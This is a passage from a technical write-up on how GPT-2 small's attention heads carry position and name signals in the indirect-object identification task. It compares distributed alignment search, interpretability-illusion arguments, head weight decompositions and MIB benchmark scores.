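The unpatched logit difference on these prompts averages about 3.3, so the three patches lower it to very roughly −0.8, −0.4 and −1.3. Replacing one coordinate out of 768 is enough to make GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher logit on average.

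The results agree well with the 2022 experiment. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position signal in the four heads' output, the mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, a fall of $4.54/3.55 = 128\%$. The full residual stream patch makes nearly the same change, but it replaces everything at END, including what other components have written there. Its effect is slightly smaller than 128%, and would probably be clearly larger if those components contributed much position information of their own. The comparison is loose because the templates differ and an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages.

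The full patch replaces all the position information at END but flips only about 55% of answers, because the token signal still favours the right name, and on many prompts that is enough. A direction should therefore be compared with the full patch, not with 100%. $v_{\text{grad}}$ achieves 90% of the full patch's FLDD. It is also somewhat unclear what the share of flipped answers measures. The longer version of the paper counts patches after which the model predicts S, which excludes cases where a third word wins. The conference version counts prompts on which IO outscored S before the patch but not after it. Both versions give the same numbers.

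The geometry above allows $v_{\text{resid}}$ to do better than the full patch, and the DAS objective rewards it for doing so. Makelov and colleagues suggest that $v_{\text{resid}}$ also does better than $v_{\text{grad}}$ partly because DAS can exploit every later head, including the backup name mover heads, while $v_{\text{grad}}$ accounts for only three. In either case, the extra effect is not evidence that $v_{\text{resid}}$ holds more of the position signal than the full activation does.

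The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of around 0.03. This agreement is better evidence than either FLDD alone, because the gradient method uses the name mover heads' attention but not the model's answers, while DAS does the reverse. The match is far from perfect, since 39% of the squared length of $v_{\text{resid}}$ lies outside $v_{\text{grad}}$.

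A successful patch along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed this by finding a misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their notion of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations.

### Which components write along it

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so its coordinate along $v_{\text{resid}}$ is the sum of the coordinates of those outputs. Makelov and colleagues measured the contribution of every attention head and MLP at END. Most contributions were small, and only those of the S-inhibition heads differed between ABB and BAB prompts, so only these heads write the order of the names along this direction. DAS found the direction without using any information about these heads.

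They also trained DAS directly on the S-inhibition heads' outputs, which gave a direction they call $v_{\text{sinhib}}$. Training on only some of the four heads produced very similar directions, so the result doesn't depend on any one head. On IOI prompts, the activation along this direction is high at words where a repeated name would come next.

A 100-dimensional subspace had a still larger effect, with an FLDD of 190% and 89% of answers flipped. (This subspace is in the output of layer 8 according to the paper's text, but in the S-inhibition heads according to a figure caption.) Under the linear approximation, the best one-dimensional patch for a single $g$ and $\Delta$ is already the best patch of any size. Extra dimensions help only because $g$ varies between heads and prompts and $\Delta$ varies between prompts, so the larger effect need not mean that the position signal occupies many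 dimensions. Since 190% is also far above the 123.6% of the full patch, much of the gain probably comes from training having more dimensions with which to exaggerate the effect.

### The same signal in the heads' weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reached a similar result without training on the task. In *Talking Heads*, they started from the matrix that turns what an S-inhibition head attends to into what it writes. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into 64 pieces:

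$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

Each piece reads along one direction and writes along a single other direction, with strength $s_i$. To find which pieces name mover head 9.9 can read, the researchers used a composition score, $\lVert W_1W_2\rVert/(\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert)$, where $W_1$ is one piece of the earlier head's matrix and $W_2$ is the matrix 9.9 uses to compare queries and keys. The score is high when 9.9 is sensitive to the direction the piece writes along.

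In each S-inhibition head, one or two pieces stood out. The top piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting a head's top piece generally reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to IO over S1 by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference.

They then tested whether this channel carries the name or the position. On 200 prompts, half in each name order, they replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a fixed vector along the output direction of its top piece, and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of this range, head 9.9 avoided the first name, and at the other end it avoided the second. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect. The vector was the same for every prompt, so it could not contain information about the names, which means position alone is enough to steer 9.9.

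However, this experiment could not have detected a token signal, because a fixed vector can't encode "avoid John" in one sentence and "avoid Lisa" in the next. The experiment shows that the direction can carry position, but it does not rule out that names also shift the activation along it.

Patching the channel between prompts gave an FLDD of 97.5% and flipped 35% of answers, a little less than $v_{\text{grad}}$. *Talking Heads* compares this with a baseline of −8%, which Makelov and colleagues got by patching the whole layer 8 MLP. This baseline is easy to beat because the MLP contributes little to the task. The channel accounts for about four-fifths of the 123.6% effect of patching the full residual stream, if the two sets of prompts are comparable.

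The four top pieces account for only part of what the heads do. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the top piece of each head, the difference between head 9.9's attention to IO and to S1 fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. The rest could come from the token signal or from position information in other pieces, and this experiment does not distinguish them. When they instead kept only the strongest piece of each head, the one with the largest $s_i$, the difference was 0.04, so the directions that these heads write to most strongly have almost nothing to do with this task.

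### Is one direction enough?

For two names, one direction reproduces roughly the whole average effect of reversing position, but it is not enough when there are more candidates. Merullo and colleagues built a task in which the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Scaling a single piece could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those between. With three pieces, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, they could direct attention to each object, and different regions of the three-dimensional space corresponded to different positions in the list. These regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the three pieces according to the correct answer's position raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The single direction seems to be the two-name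 case of a richer code for position.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examines how many dimensions the whole task requires, rather than the position signal alone. Schiffman looks for directions along which activations both vary between prompts and affect the output, then keeps as few as possible. The result is scored by AUC, the probability that the model favours a given name more strongly on a prompt where that name is right than on one where it is wrong. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the answers are reversed.

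This procedure gave a seven-dimensional subspace at the END token, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. Keeping only those seven dimensions left the AUC at 1.00, while reflecting the activation through them (reversing its deviation from the mean in each) lowered the AUC to 0.01. Reflecting through the best single dimension partly reversed the result, giving an AUC of 0.36. Removing all seven left the AUC at 0.95, so the model can find the right name without them.

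When Schiffman looked for a pair of subspaces, one at S2 and one at END, the END part shrank from seven dimensions to two. Reflecting through these two dimensions alone brought the AUC to 0.08. The drop comes at least partly from the selection rule. In the first search, Schiffman added dimensions until the reversal stopped improving, while the second search accepted an AUC of 0.10. The singular values show no sharp break, so "the dimension of IOI" depends on how complete a reversal the experimenter requires.

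These figures also do not measure the dimension of the position signal, because Schiffman's paired prompts differ in the name at S2, which changes the token and position signals together. Nor do they show that both signals fit into two dimensions. Reversing position alone usually makes the model rank the wrong name above the correct one, so a subspace can reach a low AUC while leaving most of the token signal unchanged.

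### Why a name needs more room

None of these experiments isolates a comparably small subspace for the token signal. The gradient method cannot find one because it averages out the names. DAS can train on the token as its variable, and the MIB benchmark scores DAS on token and position separately. The later decomposition by Makelov, Lange and Nanda is accurate but not compact, since it uses a separate vector for each name.

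There is good reason to expect the token signal to have more than one dimension. If it had only one, each name's key would have a coordinate on a line, and the signal for a given subject would change each name's score in proportion to that coordinate, with either a positive or a negative sign. The signal would always suppress a name at one end of the line the most, so at most two of the 100 names could ever be the most suppressed.

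Two dimensions would remove that limit. If the names' keys lay around a circle, the signal for John could point directly away from John's key and lower John's score more than any other name's. But with 100 evenly spaced names, the names on either side of John's would be suppressed 99.8% as much, so the signal would be useless if one of them were the indirect object.

The trade-off has a simple general form. Let $e_{ab}$ be the effect of the signal "avoid $a$" on the score of name $b$, divided by its effect on $a$ itself, so that $e_{aa}=1$. Ideally, $e_{ab}$ would be zero for every other name. With $N$ names and a signal of $d$ dimensions, these numbers form a matrix of rank at most $d$ whose diagonal sums to $N$. The squares of all its entries must then add up to at least $N^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal's share gives a lower limit on the typical (root mean square) side effect on other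 names:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

For 100 names, the limit is 0.70 with two dimensions, 0.30 with ten and 0.08 with 64, the number of dimensions in one head's query. Singling out every name with no side effects would take 100 dimensions.

GPT-2 small may need far fewer directions for the token signal. A compressed token signal can have positive or negative side effects on different names, so it could still favour the right name on average but fail for particular pairs, perhaps including Lisa and Katie.

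## Testing whether a direction really carries the signal

A patch along a direction can change GPT-2 small's answer even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary prompts. In the linear approximation from the previous section, the effect of a patch is $(g\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta)$, where $g$ is the direction that later heads read and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two prompts' activations. If the activations differ only along directions that later components ignore, then $g\cdot\Delta=0$ and replacing the whole activation has no effect. But a $v$ midway between the directions of $g$ and $\Delta$ overlaps with both, so patching along it has an effect of $|g||\Delta|/2$.

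### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues, who call this an interpretability illusion, illustrate it with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. The weights into its three hidden units are $(1,0,1)$ and the weights out of them are $(0,2,1)$:

$$x \;\to\; (x,\,0,\,x) \;\to\; 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but its value is zero for every input.

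Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The hidden activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

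For the last row, the coordinates of the two runs along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. Their difference is $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $4/\sqrt2$ times the direction, or $(2,2,0)$. The output is $0\cdot3+2\cdot2+1\cdot1=5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

The output alone suggests that this direction stores $x$. But the third unit still holds 1, and the change comes entirely from the second unit, which no ordinary input can set to 2. The output changed because the first unit differed between the runs and the second unit affects the output.

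### The same effect in the layer 8 MLP

The MLP in each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix $W_{out}$ turns into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of this activation space therefore have no effect on anything later. They form the nullspace of $W_{out}$, and the dimensions perpendicular to them form its rowspace.

The layer 8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS on its hidden activations at END to find a direction, $v_{\text{MLP}}$, for the order of the names. The table compares $v_{\text{MLP}}$ with $v_{\text{resid}}$, its counterpart in the residual stream. Each cell shows the FLDD, followed by the share of answers flipped.

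| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 0%, 0% | 13.9%, 0.4% |
| The whole component | −8%, 0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

Patching along $v_{\text{MLP}}$ removes nearly half of the logit difference, but replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The nullspace and rowspace components of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the strongest effect in the toy network.

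These lengths also show roughly where the 46.7% comes from. The 13.5% is for the rowspace part scaled up to length 1. Undoing the scaling multiplies it by $0.75^2$, which leaves about 8 percentage points. The other 39 come from differences between ABB and BAB prompts that $W_{out}$ maps to zero.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights whose statistics matched the real MLP's. They then added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference more than $v_{\text{MLP}}$ did. Such a direction therefore depends more on where the MLP is in the model than on what it has learned.

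Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP between components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations differ between ABB and BAB prompts because the residual stream does, and much of that difference lies in the nullspace of $W_{out}$. Some combination of hidden units can also write along any chosen residual direction, because $W_{out}$ has full rank. Adding such a combination to the nullspace part of the difference gives a direction that seems to carry the signal.

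### Checks to run on a direction

1. **Remove the part that later weights cannot read.** Rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. For an MLP, $W_{out}$ defines the unreadable part. The residual stream after layer 8 has no subspace that every later head ignores, so Makelov and colleagues counted as readable the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads' query matrices read. $v_{\text{resid}}$ has 91% of its length there, compared with about half for a random direction. The leftover part still has an FLDD of 13.9%, probably because other heads read it.

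2. **Patch the whole component.** Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation. If $v_{\text{MLP}}$ contributes 46.7 points and the whole MLP −8, the remaining 3,071 dimensions must contribute about −55. For $v_{\text{resid}}$, the corresponding figure is only −17.

3. **See which components write along the direction on ordinary prompts.** For $v_{\text{resid}}$, these are the S-inhibition heads. A patch along $v_{\text{MLP}}$ makes the MLP write along nearly the same direction, but without the patch its output there depends only weakly on the order.

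4. **Test on new names and templates.** A direction that fails has probably memorised its training prompts. Passing does not rule out the illusion, since the 46.7% for $v_{\text{MLP}}$ comes from names, objects, places and a template that were absent from training.

5. **Compare training and test scores, especially if the training set has few names.** DAS overfitted badly with only two.

The first check also works for larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave an FLDD of 62%. When Makelov and colleagues split every basis vector into its readable and unreadable parts and patched all the parts, the FLDD fell to 17%. The same procedure left the FLDD for the residual stream's 100-dimensional subspace at about 200%.

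DAS also tends to exceed the effect of the whole component on tasks other than IOI. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied this at the last state before the output in fourteen models. The directions that DAS found typically had more effect than replacing the whole state, but most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input. The same exaggeration is possible in the toy network, where patching along the direction midway between $(0,2,1)$ and $(4,0,4)$ changes the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source input was only 5. The effect of $v_{\text{resid}}$ exceeds that of the whole residual stream by 17 points, but by only 4 after removing the part that the name mover heads can't read.

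### Why the residual stream is safer

The position signal can reach the name mover heads through the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. The MLP's hidden activations contain a copy of the signal, much of it in dimensions that don't affect the MLP's output. A patch can use this copy to make the MLP produce an output it would not normally produce, while the original signal continues through the residual stream.

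At END, the residual stream has no such bypass, because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it and later heads read from it directly. A direction there can still mix a part that differs between prompts with a part that later heads read strongly, but there is no large set of dimensions that all later components fail to read.

This protection is only partial. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could fire when a patch pushed activations outside their usual range. They then trained DAS in the residual stream on a task that requires choosing between "he" and "she". In the three designs where individual neurons left their normal range, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of the successful patches. Measuring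 how far a patched activation lay from normal ones did not identify these cases, since some were closer to normal than patches that worked for the right reason.

DAS will therefore use a hidden pathway if one is available, even in the residual stream. Liu and Chen found little sign of naturally occurring hidden pathways in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on later neurons having activations outside their normal range. Their check often misses pathways in which each neuron's activation is within its normal range but the combination of activations is unusual.

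### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, argue that $v_{\text{MLP}}$ is not strange and that its success is not misleading.

They argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for all of this variation to affect the next matrix's output. A direction that follows real variation will usually have an unreadable part, meaning a part with no effect on that output. Even the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries $x$, splits into a readable part $(0,0.4,0.2)$ and an unreadable part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. An unreadable part therefore doesn't show that a direction is false. If patching along a direction controls the network's output, that is a fact about the network, and a good method should find it.

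They also point out that $v_{\text{MLP}}$ flips only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 92% of these prompts right, which they would report as a failure to find the variable. When they repeated the experiment, DAS flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the flip rate alone separated the good direction from the bad one. They blame FLDD for making the MLP result look important. If the two names share all the probability and a patch lowers the right name's share from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% although the model's behaviour has barely changed.

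In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that flip many answers, such as changing the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one answer, and that nothing suggests it would work for other facts.

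The geometric point is correct, but the calculation supporting it contains an error. Wu and colleagues report that patching only the readable part of the third unit changes the toy network's output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the first check would reject a plainly faithful direction. Their readable part has a length of about 0.45, but a patch requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5. The toy network doesn't support the check either, because it has only one output. The readable part of any direction therefore points along $(0,2,1)$, and even the misleading direction passes. The check can distinguish directions only when later weights read several dimensions, as $W_{out}$ does.

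Counting flipped answers can miss important components when several contribute to the result. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each layer 8 head separately, and none flipped any answers. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped fewer than 20%. Both are S-inhibition heads, so ruling out the MLP because it flipped only 4% would mean ruling out each of them too. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because a component that reliably removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

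A high share of flipped answers isn't conclusive either if the search is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that non-linear maps from activations to variables achieve near-perfect accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. DAS is linear, so this result does not apply to it directly.

### What remains in dispute

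The two groups agree on the main measurements, and Geiger helped write parts of the original paper. They disagree about whether $v_{\text{MLP}}$ is an artefact of patching or a real signal that the rest of the MLP normally cancels.

Which direction in the toy network is "illusory" depends on which coordinates count as the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues show that in rotated coordinates, the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ carries $x$ to the output by itself, while the original third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. They accept that their label for $v_{\text{MLP}}$ assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

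They consider cancellation unlikely because two strong signals would have to offset each other almost exactly in every MLP along the route. The experiment with random weights is harder to answer, because if DAS finds an equally effective direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, the direction in the trained MLP is not evidence of what that MLP learned.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) could help narrow the disagreement by defining a hidden pathway as one that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. It notes that such pathways can undermine claims about natural mechanisms. Intervening on $v_{\text{MLP}}$ does change the output, though weakly, but this direction does not explain how the S-inhibition heads signal to the name mover heads which name to avoid. It remains unclear how often DAS misleads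 careful users, because the IOI example flips few answers and the factual one did not have to generalise.

### Information that the model does not use properly

A direction can also contain information that has no effect on the answer. In an extreme case, the coordinate along the nullspace part of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ clearly separates ABB from BAB prompts, but patching along it does nothing. A classifier trained on activations can show that $v\cdot\Delta$ is large, but gives no information about $g\cdot v$.

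The early dip in Pythia-160M's training, with 99% probe accuracy but 41% task accuracy, is a less extreme case. *Detection Without Suppression* reports such a dip in all 15 training runs examined, across two model families. The heads that would later suppress the repeated name did not yet have large measurable effects.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested whether the decodable information was causing the wrong answers. At the lowest point of the dip, accuracy on their prompts was 31.7%. They fitted a direction that separates repeated from non-repeated names at S2 and subtracted it from the S2 activations. Accuracy fell to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much, whereas it should have risen if the direction were causing the errors. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference.

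They also qualify the earlier finding that replacing S2 with a non-repeated name helps the model during the dip. In their experiment, activations from such a name raised the logit difference by 0.953, but random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920. The improvement therefore comes from disrupting whatever is at S2, so it does not show that information about repetition in particular was harmful.

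The early model mostly lacked a head that could use S2. In the fully trained model, head 8.9 directs 93% of its attention from END to S2 and lowers the repeated name's logit. At the low point, it directed less than 1% to S2. Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849 and accuracy rose to 68.7%, so the early activations already contained enough information for a trained head to suppress the repeated name on many prompts.

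## Which of the four heads carries which signal

The whole-head patches replaced the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, so they couldn't show whether some heads carry position and others the token. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) patched every smaller set of these heads and compared the results with a simple model of what each signal should do. They match position to 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the token to 8.10, but their numbers don't support such a clean division. Head 8.10 seems to carry about a quarter of the position signal, and the whole-head scores are very weak evidence of where the token signal is.

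### Turning the signals into variables

The benchmark's causal model is a small program that stands in for GPT-2 small. It stores the subject's name in one variable and the subject's position in another. It then predicts the logit difference using the refitted formula given earlier, which has coefficients of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for the token. For an unedited prompt, it predicts 2.82. If either variable no longer matches the prompt, the sign of its term flips.

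To test whether a set of heads carries position, Mueller and colleagues copy the outputs of those heads from an edited prompt into the base prompt. In the causal model, they copy only the position variable. If the heads carry position and nothing else, the two logit differences should agree. The test for the token works the same way. These are the logit differences that the causal model predicts:

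| What the edit changes | Target when testing for position | Target when testing for the token |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | −1.19 | 2.82 |
| Token only | 2.82 | 1.29 |
| Both | −1.19 | 1.29 |

The score is the mean squared error between the target and GPT-2 small's actual logit difference, so lower is better. A set of heads gets a low score for position only if patching it reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal unchanged.

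Mueller and colleagues describe the edit that puts the indirect object's name at S2 as changing only the token signal, but it changes the position signal too. The mistake is probably only in the description, because if they had also labelled the data this way, the fitted position coefficient would have been near zero (−0.10 with the 2022 means) instead of the 2.005 they got.

### The scores for whole heads

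| Heads patched | Error for position | Error for the token |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 12.03 | 4.07 |
| 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.80 |
| 8.6 | 5.81 | 4.21 |
| 8.10 | 7.28 | 2.82 |
| All except 8.10 | 2.45 | 6.83 |
| All except 7.9 | 2.52 | 8.08 |
| All except 7.3 | 2.90 | 10.20 |
| All except 8.6 | 3.08 | 6.79 |

The six pairs, omitted here, score between 3.00 and 5.42 for position and between 3.28 and 5.71 for the token.

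The set with the lowest position error is heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, but replacing 7.9 with 8.10 raises the error by only 0.07. Head 7.9 alone carries the token signal slightly better than 8.10 alone. Mueller and colleagues name 8.10 for the token signal, perhaps because 7.9 is already in the position set and they wanted two sets that don't overlap.

### What doing nothing would score

An error of 2.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is the error from an intervention that changes nothing. The table doesn't include it, but we can estimate it from the causal model.

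Reversing position should change the logit difference by twice its coefficient, or 4.01, and the square of that is 16.1. For the token, the change is 1.54 and its square is 2.4. If the intervention does nothing, the logit difference stays around 2.82, which is the right target for one of the three edits and the wrong one for the other two. Let $\sigma^2$ be the ordinary variance of the logit difference between prompts, which adds to the error in every case. With equal numbers of the three edits, doing nothing should score

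$$\text{position: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times 16.1+\sigma^2 = 10.7+\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{token: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.4+\sigma^2 = 1.6+\sigma^2$$

Variengien reported a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean for the earlier prompts. The same ratio would make $\sigma^2$ about 0.7 here, but the value could well be higher because the benchmark uses 43 templates instead of 15. It should not exceed 2.08, the lowest error that any method achieved, because even a perfect intervention would not remove this variation. With $\sigma^2$ in this range, doing nothing would give an error between 11.4 and 12.8 for position and between 2.3 and 3.7 for the token.

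The position result easily meets this standard, since 2.45 is about a fifth of the do-nothing score. The token result doesn't meet it, because the best whole-head score, 2.80, is within the range for doing nothing.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- **The three edits are equally common.** The benchmark supplies each of them for every prompt, but Mueller and colleagues discard cases in which the model fails on the base prompt or an edited one, and this could shift the mix.
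- **The average unpatched logit difference is 2.82.** Discarding failures may raise it. An average 0.5 higher would add about 1.3 to the do-nothing score for the token.
- **The variation between prompts is similar to that in the earlier work.** A single word can matter a great deal. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. Filtering would remove most prompts like these.
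- **Patching leaves that variation unchanged.** This can't be exactly right along with the other assumptions, because patching 7.3 alone gives a token error of 4.07, which is above the whole estimated range.

Head 7.3 offers some support for the position estimate, because its position error of 12.03 is about what would be expected from a patch with almost no effect.

### Position can pass for token

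Another problem with the token scores is that a head that carries no information about the subject's name can still score above zero.

Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.8 whenever position changes and has no effect when only the token changes. When both change, the token target is a drop of 1.54. The head's drop is about half of that, although the position change causes it, and it reduces the squared error from 2.36 to about 0.54. When only position changes, the head adds a squared error of 0.64. The mean squared error over the three edits falls from 1.57 to 1.18, before adding $\sigma^2$.

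So a head will tend to score well on the token test if its position effect is modest, and badly if it is large. We need the heads' position effects to see how much of each head's score this could explain.

The table contains enough information to estimate them. Both columns presumably come from the same patched runs and differ only in their targets, so subtracting one from the other cancels $\sigma^2$. Let $p$ be the share of the full position effect that a set of heads produces, and $t$ its share of the full token effect. If the two effects add and the edits are equally common,

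$$\text{position error} - \text{token error} = 9.15 - 17.33\,p - 0.96\,t$$

The token term is small enough to ignore, since it changes the estimate of $p$ by at most about 0.06 for any $t$ between 0 and 1. For head 8.10, the difference is $7.28-2.82=4.46$, which gives $p=0.27$. The same calculation gives 0.44 for 8.6, 0.23 for 7.9 and 0.07 for 7.3.

These shares sum to 1.01. The calculation doesn't require them to sum to 1, so this is decent evidence that the formula's assumptions are roughly right. The estimates for pairs and triples are also within 0.11 of the sums of their members' shares, except that the estimate for 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 together is 0.17 higher than the sum.

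On this estimate, the supposed token head carries slightly more of the position signal than 7.9, which Mueller and colleagues put in the position set. Without any token information, 7.9 and 8.10 would still beat doing nothing on the token test by 0.37 and 0.33, and they would rank first and second among the four heads, as they do in the table. Their low token errors are therefore not good evidence that they carry the token signal. They could still carry it, but the formula can't measure $t$ because the coefficient of $t$ is so small.

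The position scores have a milder version of this problem. Patching all four heads should reverse position completely, with errors only from the unwanted change in the token, giving a score of about $1.6+\sigma^2$, which is between 2.3 and 3.7. Leaving out 8.10 may therefore be no better than patching all four.

### Looking inside the heads

Mueller and colleagues also searched for parts of the heads' outputs that carry each variable. They used about 30,000 training examples and compared these methods:

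| What the patch replaces | Error for position | Error for the token |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Coordinates chosen by a learned mask | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components chosen by a learned mask | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Best set of whole heads, as they report it | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS learned 32 directions for each variable. The mask gives every coordinate of the heads' outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes each number towards 0 or 1, so the mask ends up selecting some coordinates to copy. For principal components, Mueller and colleagues first rotated the outputs so that the new coordinates follow the directions of greatest variation, then trained a mask on those coordinates.

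All three methods do about equally well for position, and only slightly better than patching whole heads. This would make sense if patching three whole heads already reverses most of the position signal and the smaller token signal interferes little.

DAS lowers the token error by 0.74 compared with patching all of 8.10. The effect described above can't explain such a large gain. A patch that carries only position can reduce the token error to $1.18+\sigma^2$ at best, and 8.10 would already be at about $1.25+\sigma^2$ if it carried no token information. Unless DAS reduces the variation between prompts, its subspace must contain token information and leave out much of the position information. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the token signal can be separated from position.

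DAS is less likely to exaggerate here than in the earlier experiments, because squared error penalises a patch for overshooting its target, whereas the earlier objective rewarded any further increase in the target's logit. But 32 directions are many more than the single direction that carries most of the position effect, and these scores don't show how many of the 32 are necessary.

### Changing one attribute at a time

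The sum of vectors that Makelov and colleagues fitted in 2024, with one each for the IO name, the S name and the order, provides a different way to separate the signals. To change the subject from John to Lisa in an activation $a$, they compute

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{S=\text{John}} + u_{S=\text{Lisa}}$$

They change the order in the same way and leave the name vectors alone.

They made these edits in the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads at once. They compared this with patching in the heads' real outputs from a prompt that differs only in the chosen attribute, and counted how often the model's top prediction was the same. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every stage of the circuit that they tested.

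For edits to the subject's name, however, the unedited model already gave the same answer as the real patch most of the time, so the token test is again hard to fail. This may be because IO usually keeps the higher logit. Wang and colleagues found that a random token signal lowered the logit difference only from 3.55 to 2.45. The order edit is more informative because reversing position often changes the answer. It shows that swapping one vector in each head can have much the same effect as replacing all of the heads' position information, with the name vectors still in place.

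Makelov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on each head separately, without giving the autoencoders the attributes. In the S-inhibition heads, they found mostly features related to names and some related to position. Only 7.3 had many features for the gender usually associated with a name. Because the position effect of 7.3 is small, these gender features may be a clue to what it does.

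Counting features is a poor way to measure a signal, because an autoencoder can miss a signal that matters when a slightly larger one is present. In the queries of name mover 10.0, the autoencoders found a feature for almost every IO name but never more than 22 features for subject names, even though removing either attribute changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The IO vectors were slightly longer, and shrinking them made more subject features appear.

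Better autoencoders narrow the gap with the supervised vectors. The follow-up post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* reports that autoencoders trained on IOI prompts are nearly as good for editing, and the later conference paper by Makelov and colleagues finds newer designs competitive. These comparisons test how well the features control the model, but they don't test how the signals divide among the four heads.

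*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part of the benchmark's first public contest about locating variables, and that it submitted nothing for IOI. The contest therefore produced no results to compare with the benchmark's own IOI scores for this part. On other tasks, the team's two extensions of DAS both beat DAS, for instance raising accuracy from 58% to 70% when isolating a city's country in Llama 3.1. One of them adds a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so a better IOI score from it would need extra checks.

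### Separate heads or shared heads

The evidence suggests that the same heads carry both signals, in subspaces that an experimenter can change more or less separately. It is much stronger for position, to which heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 all contribute substantially, 8.6 most of all. The estimate for 8.10 fits the earlier experiment in *Talking Heads*, where a fixed vector in that head's output was enough to steer name mover 9.9 towards either name. Putting such a vector there could work even if the head normally carried only the token signal, but patching the head from an ordinary prompt would then produce no position effect.

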